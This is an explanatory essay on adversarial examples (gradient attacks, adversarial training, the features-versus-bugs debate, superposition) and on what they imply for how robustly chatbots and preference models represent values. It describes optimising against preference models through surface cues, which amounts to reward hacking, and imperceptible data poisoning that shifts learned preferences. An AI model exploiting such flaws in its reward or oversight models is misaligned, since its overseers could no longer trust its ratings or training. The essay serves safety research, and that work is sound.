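# What adversarial vulnerability implies about how robustly learned values are represented

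## Adversarial examples and the question they raise about learned values

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err, although the right answer remains clear to a person. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs by the object in them, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the picture. It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

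A network that labels ordinary photographs well tolerates most changes that people cannot see, so it is surprising that invisible changes chosen to mislead it can make it fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which named adversarial examples, compared chosen changes with random noise on handwritten digits. The network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but chosen changes about sixteen times smaller brought its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on a separate set of digits, so the errors were not specific to one training run. Newer systems have the same weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) includes a case in which a model that describes pictures in words calls a military tank an ambulance.

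### How an attack finds the change

A network's answer depends on its input and on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Error is measured by the loss L, which grows as the answer moves away from the correct one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast L would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters against the gradient.

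An attack runs the same calculation on the other variable. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, compresses this to "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues needed a single step:

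δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and δ the change to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of change, up or down, for each pixel value, and ε sets the size of the step.

Such a small step matters because its effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every term in the sum increases. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total rises by ε·m·n. For illustration, with 150,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a purely linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on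 a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink. They argued that deep networks also behave almost linearly, because designers build them that way to make them easy to train.

That explains well why the search takes so little computation. It leaves open why the weights point in the directions they do, and the dispute over what adversarial examples mean is largely about that question.

### Perturbation budgets and adversarial training

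Researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an image under a stated measure of distance. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, which would make the test meaningless. The most common measure caps the change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255, for example, allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Researchers use the budget as a proxy for human judgement, assuming that nobody would relabel a picture after so small a change.

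Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the budget to restate what training should aim for. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data, E[L(θ, x, y)]. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget S:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum defends against it by training the model on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer starts from a point near each training image, takes a gradient step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. The trainer then updates the parameters as usual, using the altered image with the original label. If the loss were close to zero for every allowed δ, no allowed attack could succeed.

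The weak point is the word "every", because gradient steps find bad inputs without proving that they are the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the resulting losses were close together. This is decent evidence that much worse inputs would not be easy to find, but it does not rule out isolated exceptions.

Their own adversarially trained network kept 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (2026) puts the robust models it compares at 27–64% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and at 26–64% on the larger photographs of ImageNet with half that budget. These models also do worse on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same design. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports the highest recent figure, 76.6% on CIFAR-10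 at 8/255, using a different method that builds randomness into the model. Such a model needs a different attack procedure, so its score is not exactly comparable with the others. It still misclassifies nearly a quarter of the pictures, on a task that Carlini says any five-year-old can do.

### Representations and directions

The question of values arises with a different kind of model, the chatbot. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, and it recognises the request as dangerous but answers anyway. We need to say what "recognises" refers to inside a network, because otherwise this description sounds like a contradiction or a figure of speech.

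A network computes several layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input. If a layer has 4,000 numbers, each input becomes a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some property varies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of pictures of different cats, which all lie far along the directions for "furriness" and "pointy-earedness" and so end up near one another.

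Researchers can find a direction for harmfulness by averaging a model's activations over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did roughly this with chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Researchers can test the resulting vector in two ways. Checking whether a new request's position along the vector predicts that the request is harmful tests for a correlation. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs and observing the output, which is called steering, provides evidence of cause.

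It is easy to read too much into a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the claim that a model represents a feature as a direction is well defined only for a particular model, a particular place in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector estimated from a limited set of examples may also capture other differences between the two groups being compared. If the harmful requests happened to be longer, for example, the "harmfulness" vector could partly reflect length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that networks encode nearly all features as directions, from a weak one, that they encode some features this way, and the chatbot example requires only the weak one.

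### From "panda" to "harmful"

Training on labelled photographs produced a boundary around "panda" with so many errors that a simple search can find one next to an ordinary picture. People infer from this that training on human judgements about text may have produced a boundary around "harmful", or "good for the user", with errors that are just as easy to find.

Goodfellow and colleagues made an early version of this point when they compared image classifiers to a "Potemkin village", convincing only on natural data. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, applies it to values. He argues that a function that judges whether an action looks good, and is almost always right on natural inputs, becomes unsafe once it guides a huge search through unnatural ones, even if nobody intends harm. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation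 FAR.AI, is mainly concerned with helper models that score or check a stronger system, because training rewards the stronger system for finding inputs that the helper misjudges. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early writers on AI alignment, disagreed in 2018 about, among other things, whether more capacity and more adversarial training would eventually remove such errors.

The analogy with images is loose in at least one important way, because there is a workable measure of how small a change to an image is, but none for a request. Adding one word can make a harmless question dangerous, while completely rewording a dangerous question can leave it just as dangerous. Carlini observes that nobody has a mathematical function that returns 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He accepts that text might be easier to defend than images, since an attacker has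 far fewer dimensions to work with, but he worries that nobody could tell whether a defence had worked.

### Features or bugs

The strength of the inference also depends on why the errors exist, and there are two possible explanations. The first is that the model uses real patterns that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from inputs to numbers, and calls it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a change within the budget can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a faint texture that correlates with pandas can serve as well as black ears. The paper's main evidence is an experiment in which networks learned to classify normal images from a training set that looks wrongly labelled to people.

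On the other reading, the boundary is accidentally wrong in places where the training data did not determine it. Davis describes a case in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a slightly larger one around the same centre. The network made no errors on ten million random test points. But its boundary was an ellipsoid that crossed the spheres along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points that random sampling almost never hit. No hidden pattern in the data caused these errors.

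Both non-robust features and bugs in individual networks can produce adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that vulnerability can have causes other than non-robust features, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often each cause is responsible. They attacked one network and showed the altered images to four more of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the outputs of those four hardly changed, the researchers counted the error as a bug of the attacked network. If they did change, the attack had probably altered a pattern that all the networks use. On CIFAR-10, under the loosest of three cut-offs, bugs made up 64% of successful attacks at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The method assumes that separate training runs settle on the same patterns,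 which the researchers say will not hold for some designs and datasets.

The two readings would have different consequences for a concept like "harmful". Suppose dangerous requests in the training data tend to use blunt words. A model that relies on bluntness has learned a real pattern in its data, so every model trained on the same data will probably share the flaw, and a second model would be a poor safeguard. If the boundary is merely irregular, a second model's boundary will be irregular in different places, so it may catch what the first one missed.

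### Three questions about a learned concept

A chatbot's explanation of how to build a bomb does not by itself show that the chatbot never learned what "harmful" means. That conclusion treats three separate questions as one, and the evidence can support a different answer to each.

The models that Zhao and colleagues studied appear to encode the concept of harmfulness. The researchers collected harmful requests that a model had answered and looked at its activations at the last word of each request. These activations were closer to those for harmful requests the model had refused than to those for harmless requests, so the wrong answers had not come from a failure to distinguish the two kinds.

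That encoding only partly governs what the model does. A few positions later, at the very end of the prompt, the same requests were represented like the harmless ones that the model had accepted. The researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a test that distinguishes harmfulness from refusal. They took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along a separate refusal direction, which makes the model decline requests without the added question, generally left the answer at "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction also makes the model refuse harmless requests, so harmfulness does influence behaviour, but only loosely. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found something similar in a multilingual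 model, where the change in activations that accompanies a refusal is almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. Such a model can detect harm equally well in several languages and still refuse unevenly across them. The distinction matters in practice because, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes, a model that fails to use an intact representation needs a repair to how it uses it, whereas a degraded representation calls for more or better safety data.

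The comparison of answered and refused requests cannot show whether the boundary stays where people would put it when someone searches for exceptions, because it used plainly worded requests that nobody had optimised to look harmless. The panda example does test this. GoogLeNet separates pandas from gibbons in ordinary photographs and labels them accordingly, so it encodes the distinction and uses it, but it fails when someone searches for exceptions. The chatbot fails earlier, on a plain request, and its failure is no evidence either way about how its boundary around "harmful" would hold up under such a search.

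A good score under attack would not settle the question either. It means that a model's labels stay the same under perturbations up to a set size, but those labels can still be wrong. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes this point in its title.

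## Classifiers trained on wrongly labelled images

If adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the training data, a new network should be able to learn those patterns from adversarial examples alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks on wrongly labelled images. The networks did learn, but researchers have since disagreed about why. The answer matters for learned values because it bears on what a model has learned when it agrees with people on ordinary cases.

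### Useful features and robust ones

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that it averages 0 over the data with a variance of 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the most harmful allowed change δ for each image:

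E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test with some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

A small example shows what happens when training rewards only usefulness. Suppose each picture consists of 401 numbers. One number, "shape", averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the other 400, "texture", average +0.1 and −0.1. Each number also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Shape alone gives the right class 84.1% of the time, and a single texture number does so only 54.0% of the time. But the sum of the 400 texture numbers averages +40 or −40 with a standard deviation of 20, so it gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The best linear classifier weights each number by its average and is right 98.7% of the time.

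An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.2 can lower the average for shape from 1 to 0.8. The same attack moves the texture total by 80, from +40 to −40, which matches the other class. The classifier's accuracy drops to about 7.6%. A classifier that used only shape would fall from 84.1% to 78.8%, the best any linear classifier can do under this attack.

The vulnerable classifier is the correct solution to the problem it was given, so more data or a better optimiser would only bring a learner closer to it. It has learned shape, and gives it ten times the weight of any single texture number, but the 400 texture numbers together outweigh shape.

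Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built useful, non-robust features from real images. To separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, he added up many linear features that were each non-robust and nearly useless, and the sum was useful but still non-robust. He also found a gap in the definition, which counts a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one as useful and non-robust, even though the non-robust part doesn't predict the label.

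### Rebuilding the data from a robust network

If vulnerability comes from non-robust features, then a network trained only on robust ones should be robust without adversarial training. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the training picture's label. They chose the unrelated picture without regard to that label, so anything left of its original content could not help predict the label.

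They measured the size of an attack by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Attacks of size up to 0.25 cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 95.3% to 4.5% when it had learned from the original pictures. A network trained the same way on the rebuilt pictures scored 85.4% without an attack and 48.2% with one. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary network instead, the figures were 87.7% and 0.8%. The training method was the same throughout, so the difference in robustness must have come from the data.

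This robustness was limited, though. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, the network trained on rebuilt pictures kept 21.9% accuracy, against 70.9% for an adversarially trained one. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cap on the change to each pixel, accuracy fell to 2.0% at 8/255, against 61.6% with adversarial training. They then rebuilt the dataset again, using the network that had learned from the rebuilt pictures. The new pictures looked like their starting pictures, as they do when the source is an ordinary network, which suggests that the non-robust features had come back. They argue that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick out again. If that is right, a dataset cannot by itself determine which features a network will use.

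### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training picture. They altered the picture so that the network would assign it to the target class, then stored it under that class's label. On CIFAR-10, they limited the alteration to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. In one version of the experiment, they chose the targets at random. In the other, they moved each class on to the next, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran both versions on restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

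The new networks then faced ordinary test pictures with their correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is lower than the random one but more surprising, because with fixed targets the visible animal predicts the training label perfectly. A network that learned this rule would call every ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. Instead, the network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it had mostly learned the faint pattern rather than the rule based on the visible animal. When the researchers made the altered pictures by attacking a robust network, the network trained on them gave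 the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

The same thing happens in the shape and texture example. Suppose we shift every number by 0.2 towards the other class and label the picture with that class. Relative to the new label, shape then averages 0.8 in the wrong direction and each texture number averages 0.1 in the right direction. The best linear classifier for these data gives shape a negative weight but still gets 93.1% of ordinary pictures right.

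These results show that non-robust features are enough to classify pictures, but not how much an ordinary network relies on them. In the same study, adversarial training, which discourages their use, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points, so a network can do most of the task without them.

The finding extends beyond photographs of animals. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target version on five sets of small medical images. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised average accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on slides the researchers had altered with blur, noise or contrast changes. Fragile patterns therefore helped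 on images like those in training and seem to have hurt once the images changed, even without an attacker.

Non-robust features may also mislead networks on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and a robust network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was wrong and the robust one right on 2,140 of them, while the reverse held for 5,002. Any two networks disagree on some pictures, so the count alone is weak evidence. Filtering out fine detail, however, corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of the 2,140. When the researchers transplanted that detail onto other photographs, the network gave them the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. This fits poorly with the idea that a non-robust feature is a free-standing pattern, like texture in the example above, because the detail rarely misled the network outside the picture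 it came from.

### Fragile by whose measure

Whether a feature counts as fragile depends on how people choose to measure the size of a change. The best linear classifier in the shape and texture example scores 7.6% when an attack can move each number by up to 0.2, but 97.9% when the limit of 0.2 applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Moving all 401 numbers by 0.2 is a small change to each one, but it has a Euclidean length of 4.0, nearly the distance of 4.5 between the averages of the two classes.

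Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this point for two classes that form Gaussian clouds, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. A learner that fits these clouds by maximum likelihood acquires its own measure of distance. A step counts as large for the learner if it goes in a direction in which the data vary little. The attacker, however, pays for a change according to its Euclidean length, at a price C. The attack then adds the following amount to the loss:

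tr[(I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

Here d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A direction in which the data have variance σ contributes (Cσ / (Cσ − 1))² − 1 to the added loss, and this grows as σ shrinks towards 1/C. For a given total variance, the added loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, because the learner's measure and the attacker's then differ only in scale. With C = 10 and a total variance of 2, for example, the added loss is 0.47 if two directions have variance 1 each, and 3.12 if they have variances 1.8 and 0.2.

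The learner in this theorem recovers the true μ and Σ. It is vulnerable because the geometry of the data doesn't match the distance measure that people chose. Adversarial training doesn't change the learned mean, but it mixes the identity matrix into the learned covariance, so the classifier depends less on directions in which the data vary little. The researchers therefore describe it as a way to impose a human prior on what the model learns. The setting is much simpler than photographs, and its loss measures likelihood rather than wrong answers, so the theorem shows that such a mismatch can fully explain vulnerability, but not that it does so in real networks.

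Robustness does not always reduce accuracy. The same paper includes a two-dimensional example in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces the robust one.

### Leaks and bugs

One objection to the experiment with wrong labels is that the attack may have put robust features into the pictures. For example, random labels have no correlation with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but an attack that pushes each picture slightly towards its assigned label creates a small correlation, which a network could learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures using only ten features that he could prove robust. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary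 test set. He describes this as "out of 88%", but 88% is the restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak is proportionally larger than his comparison suggests. He also notes that non-linear features might reveal more of it. Mouton's group also used random targets, so the same doubt applies to their medical results.

With fixed targets, Goh got 6.8%, below chance, and found no sign of a leak. Robust features in that dataset strongly indicate the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot change that. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, say they designed the fixed-target version partly for this reason. This version also answers Goh's point about the definition. If the non-robust features were only robust features contaminated with something useless, the attack would have flipped the useless part, and the new network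 would have learned the wrong class from the rest.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing to learn. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as the one under attack and searched for changes that would fool that network while leaving the others correct. In symbols, his attack minimises

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

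where f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the target class and y the correct one. At a budget of 8/255 this fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time. A freshly trained network made the same mistake on only 0.8% of the pictures, against 52.1% for an ordinary attack.

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these pictures, which lacked the faint pattern. The new network learned the visible pattern instead, giving the shifted label for 75.9% of ordinary test pictures and the correct label for 2.5%, compared with 23.7% correct when he used an ordinary attack.

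Nakkiran's figures for the ordinary attack also qualify the original result. With that attack, his network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time, more often than the correct one, whereas the network of Ilyas and colleagues gave the correct label more often. When Nakkiran instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the correct label was again more common, at 33.2% against 27.3%. Whether a network relies more on the faint pattern or the visible one therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

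Nakkiran also built a dataset whose patterns cannot be the cause of a network's vulnerability. The pictures are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture, although the same network had been robust after one pass through the data. He suggests this happens because a network can fit a black picture labelled "white" among thousands of correctly labelled ones only if its output changes very steeply around that picture.

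Engstrom and colleagues replied that their main claim still holds, because removing bugs from models will not remove adversarial vulnerability as long as useful non-robust features exist. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. The original study trained five network designs on fixed-target pictures made by attacking one network. The better a design learned from those pictures, the more often adversarial examples made for the attacked network fooled it. Nakkiran's pictures fit this trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn useful features from them.

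Nakkiran's images also count against Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network was simply being distilled from the old one, which had in effect supplied the labels. The old network supplied the labels for Nakkiran's images in the same way, but training on them did not reproduce that network.

This evidence favours features as the main cause of ordinary adversarial examples. A plain gradient attack finds features by default, whereas Nakkiran needed ten extra networks and an added term to find pure bugs. At very small budgets, however, Crawford and colleagues attributed many of the successful attacks to bugs. They also found that bugs are easy to disturb. When they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training, ordinary adversarial examples at a budget of 16/255 kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples made by Nakkiran's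 method went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

### Useful for what

A feature that predicts labels may be useless for any other purpose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using the pictures that Ilyas's method rebuilds from an ordinary network. They trained networks on these pictures with labels and in three ways without labels: recognising two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations from each method and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust features.

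Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. That is a fair description, but it changes the meaning of "useful". Under the original definition, a feature only has to correlate with the label to be useful. A feature can meet that definition and still score low under a training method that uses no labels, because such a method may not reward encoding it.

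Adversarial examples transferred easily between networks of different designs when both were trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when their design was the same. Two networks therefore seem to share a flaw mainly because they were trained on the same objective.

### What this predicts for a learned preference

Suppose a model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer by training on a large set of their choices. Correctness predicts those choices well. Length, a confident tone, tidy headings and agreement with the reader may each predict them weakly. Correctness corresponds to shape in the shape and texture example, and the other features correspond to texture.

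If the features reading is right, a model that predicts the choices as well as possible will use all of these properties. Better optimisation on the same data will not remove the flaw, and may make it worse by finding weak cues that a cruder model missed. A search for highly rated answers can then change many of the cues at once, as the attacker changed the texture numbers. A second model trained on the same choices would be a poor safeguard, but one trained towards a different goal might do better, if the results on transfer also hold outside images. To remove the flaw, developers would have to collect choices in which the cues no longer predict what people prefer, or constrain what the model may rely on.

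The bugs reading is more hopeful. People comparing answers sometimes pick the worse one, and a model that fits every such mistake may develop abrupt exceptions around them, like the network that learned the black and white pictures. Training on the same data might avoid these exceptions if it stopped earlier, smoothed the model's output or averaged several models. A closer fit alone would not help, since that is what made the network fragile.

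One experiment by Crawford and colleagues bears on both predictions, though only for images. They improved optimisation with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters are changed slightly. On the same data, this cut the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64% to 28%, but it did not make the features that separately trained networks share any less fragile. The average change per pixel needed to alter one of these features stayed at 0.013, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

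The features reading also implies that people who check training data by eye can miss what a network will learn from it. Nakkiran points out that the fixed-target result works in reverse: someone could keep every label correct, alter the images imperceptibly, and produce a network that calls cats birds and dogs deer, by his calculation 43.7% of the time. If preferences behave the same way, a set of human choices could look right to every reviewer, and a model trained on it could still learn different preferences.

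Under either reading, the model may still represent the intended value. The linear classifier in the example gave shape its largest single weight and still failed under attack. A model could likewise give correctness more weight than any other property and still prefer a wrong answer that has enough of the lower-weighted properties. Researchers can look for this by giving the model choices in which a value conflicts with a surface preference. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may also cause errors that fit neither reading neatly, because a change aimed at one feature disturbs others.

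## Features that share the same dimensions

A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must represent some of them in overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and some interpretability researchers think it is a major cause of adversarial examples. If they are right, a small change to an input can mislead a network that has learned the right concept, even when the change contains nothing that predicts the wrong answer.

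### More features than dimensions

Suppose a layer encodes each feature i as a direction fᵢ, a vector of length 1. The layer's activations h are then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by aᵢ, the strength of that feature in the input. To find the strength of feature j, a later layer projects h onto fⱼ, which gives

fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the correct answer and the sum is interference. The interference would vanish if all the directions were perpendicular, but a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, and many networks need far more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. ResNet-18, a common image network, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among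 more than 128,000 word pieces using 4,096.

Networks can tolerate this interference because most features are absent from any one input. A photograph of a panda contains no trombones or traffic lights, so most terms in the sum are zero. Training can also give the readout a negative bias, a constant that pushes small interference below zero, where the next step discards it.

An attacker can defeat both protections. Suppose a target feature overlaps 100 others by 0.05 each. Nudging each of the others by 0.1 in the worst direction adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target. If the nudges had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically move the target by about 0.05. A bias of −0.2 would therefore absorb nearly all random interference but leave 0.3 of the attack's 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that an attacker can repeat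 this at every layer, because the false activations in one layer are the inputs to the next.

As in the panda example, many small changes add up. But here the overlaps are a side effect of storing features in the same dimensions, and the 100 features don't have to be related to the target.

The danger also depends on how one measures the change. Suppose the attacker can adjust every feature directly, by at most 0.1 each. The target feature then rises by 0.1 from its own adjustment and by 0.5 through the overlaps, for a total of six times the rise without superposition. If the limit is instead a Euclidean length of 1.0 for the whole change, the attacker can raise the target by 1.0 without overlaps and by only about 1.12 with them. Overlaps of this size matter most when an attacker can easily make many small changes, as with the pixels of a photograph.

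### Changing the crowding in toy models

Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed the link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022, using a toy model small enough for them to see every feature. Gorton and Lewis extended that work with a network trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They measured superposition as features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. The sum approximates the number of learned features because each learned feature has a weight vector of length close to 1.

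Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through the data. When every feature is present in every input, interference is constant and the network avoids it by storing fewer features. When features are rare, it stores more of them. They trained 30 models, in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, and attacked each model by changing its inputs by a tenth of the average input's length. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the network arranged features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, which leaves each feature with only one other to interfere with it.

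Making features rarer also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since fewer active features give an attack fewer routes through the network. Their second experiment answers the concern better because it compares models trained on equally sparse data. They trained new models on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, and these models were more robust and had fewer features per dimension. In the example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models also withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

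Superposition is much harder to measure in a full-sized network, because nobody knows the true list of features. Gorton and Lewis used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Superposition should increase the error, because there are more features to list and more of them are active at once. Gorton and Lewis tested versions of ResNet18 that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several perturbation budgets. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately when allowed the same number of directions per input.

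Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower the autoencoder's error. But adversarial training reduces a network's use of non-robust features, so a robust network may have fewer features to store. Superposition may therefore have fallen because the network became robust, without contributing to that robustness. Testing this would require reducing superposition directly in a real network and then attacking it, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do. They suggest that superposition may be the primary explanation of adversarial examples, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that it is a cause in toy models and that real networks behave as one would expect if it were a cause there too.

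### Why the same attack fools several networks

Overlaps between features could also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues studied this with a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input is a list of numbers, each number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class has the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the list into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than k, and then names the class. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

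For an attack that makes class t look more likely than the correct class c, they derived the best change to the input:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_c)

The network compresses its input and reads classes t and c along the directions w_t and w_c, so the best attack on the choice between them changes the evidence for any class i in proportion to wᵢ · (w_t − w_c). If all the class directions were at right angles, this change would be zero for every class except t and c. When they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for classes that have no bearing on the choice. These changes look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know how the network has arranged its classes.

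An ordinary gradient search found nearly the same changes as the formula. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. We should expect this agreement, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two classes.

Attacks made for one network transferred to another only 5% of the time when the two had arranged their features differently, but the rate rose to 98% as the arrangements converged. Correlations in the data limit how a network can arrange its features, so networks trained on similar data tend to develop the same overlaps. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to networks learning the same non-robust features. In the toy task, networks that use the same features must also arrange them similarly for attacks to transfer.

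Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. Most of these networks had a narrow layer just before the output to force the classes to overlap. Successful attacks had the structure the theory predicts. The same structure appeared without the narrow layer when a standard penalty on large weights compressed the representation.

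They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The shape and texture classifier, for example, has no hidden features that could share dimensions, but it still fails under attack.

### More features and more robustness

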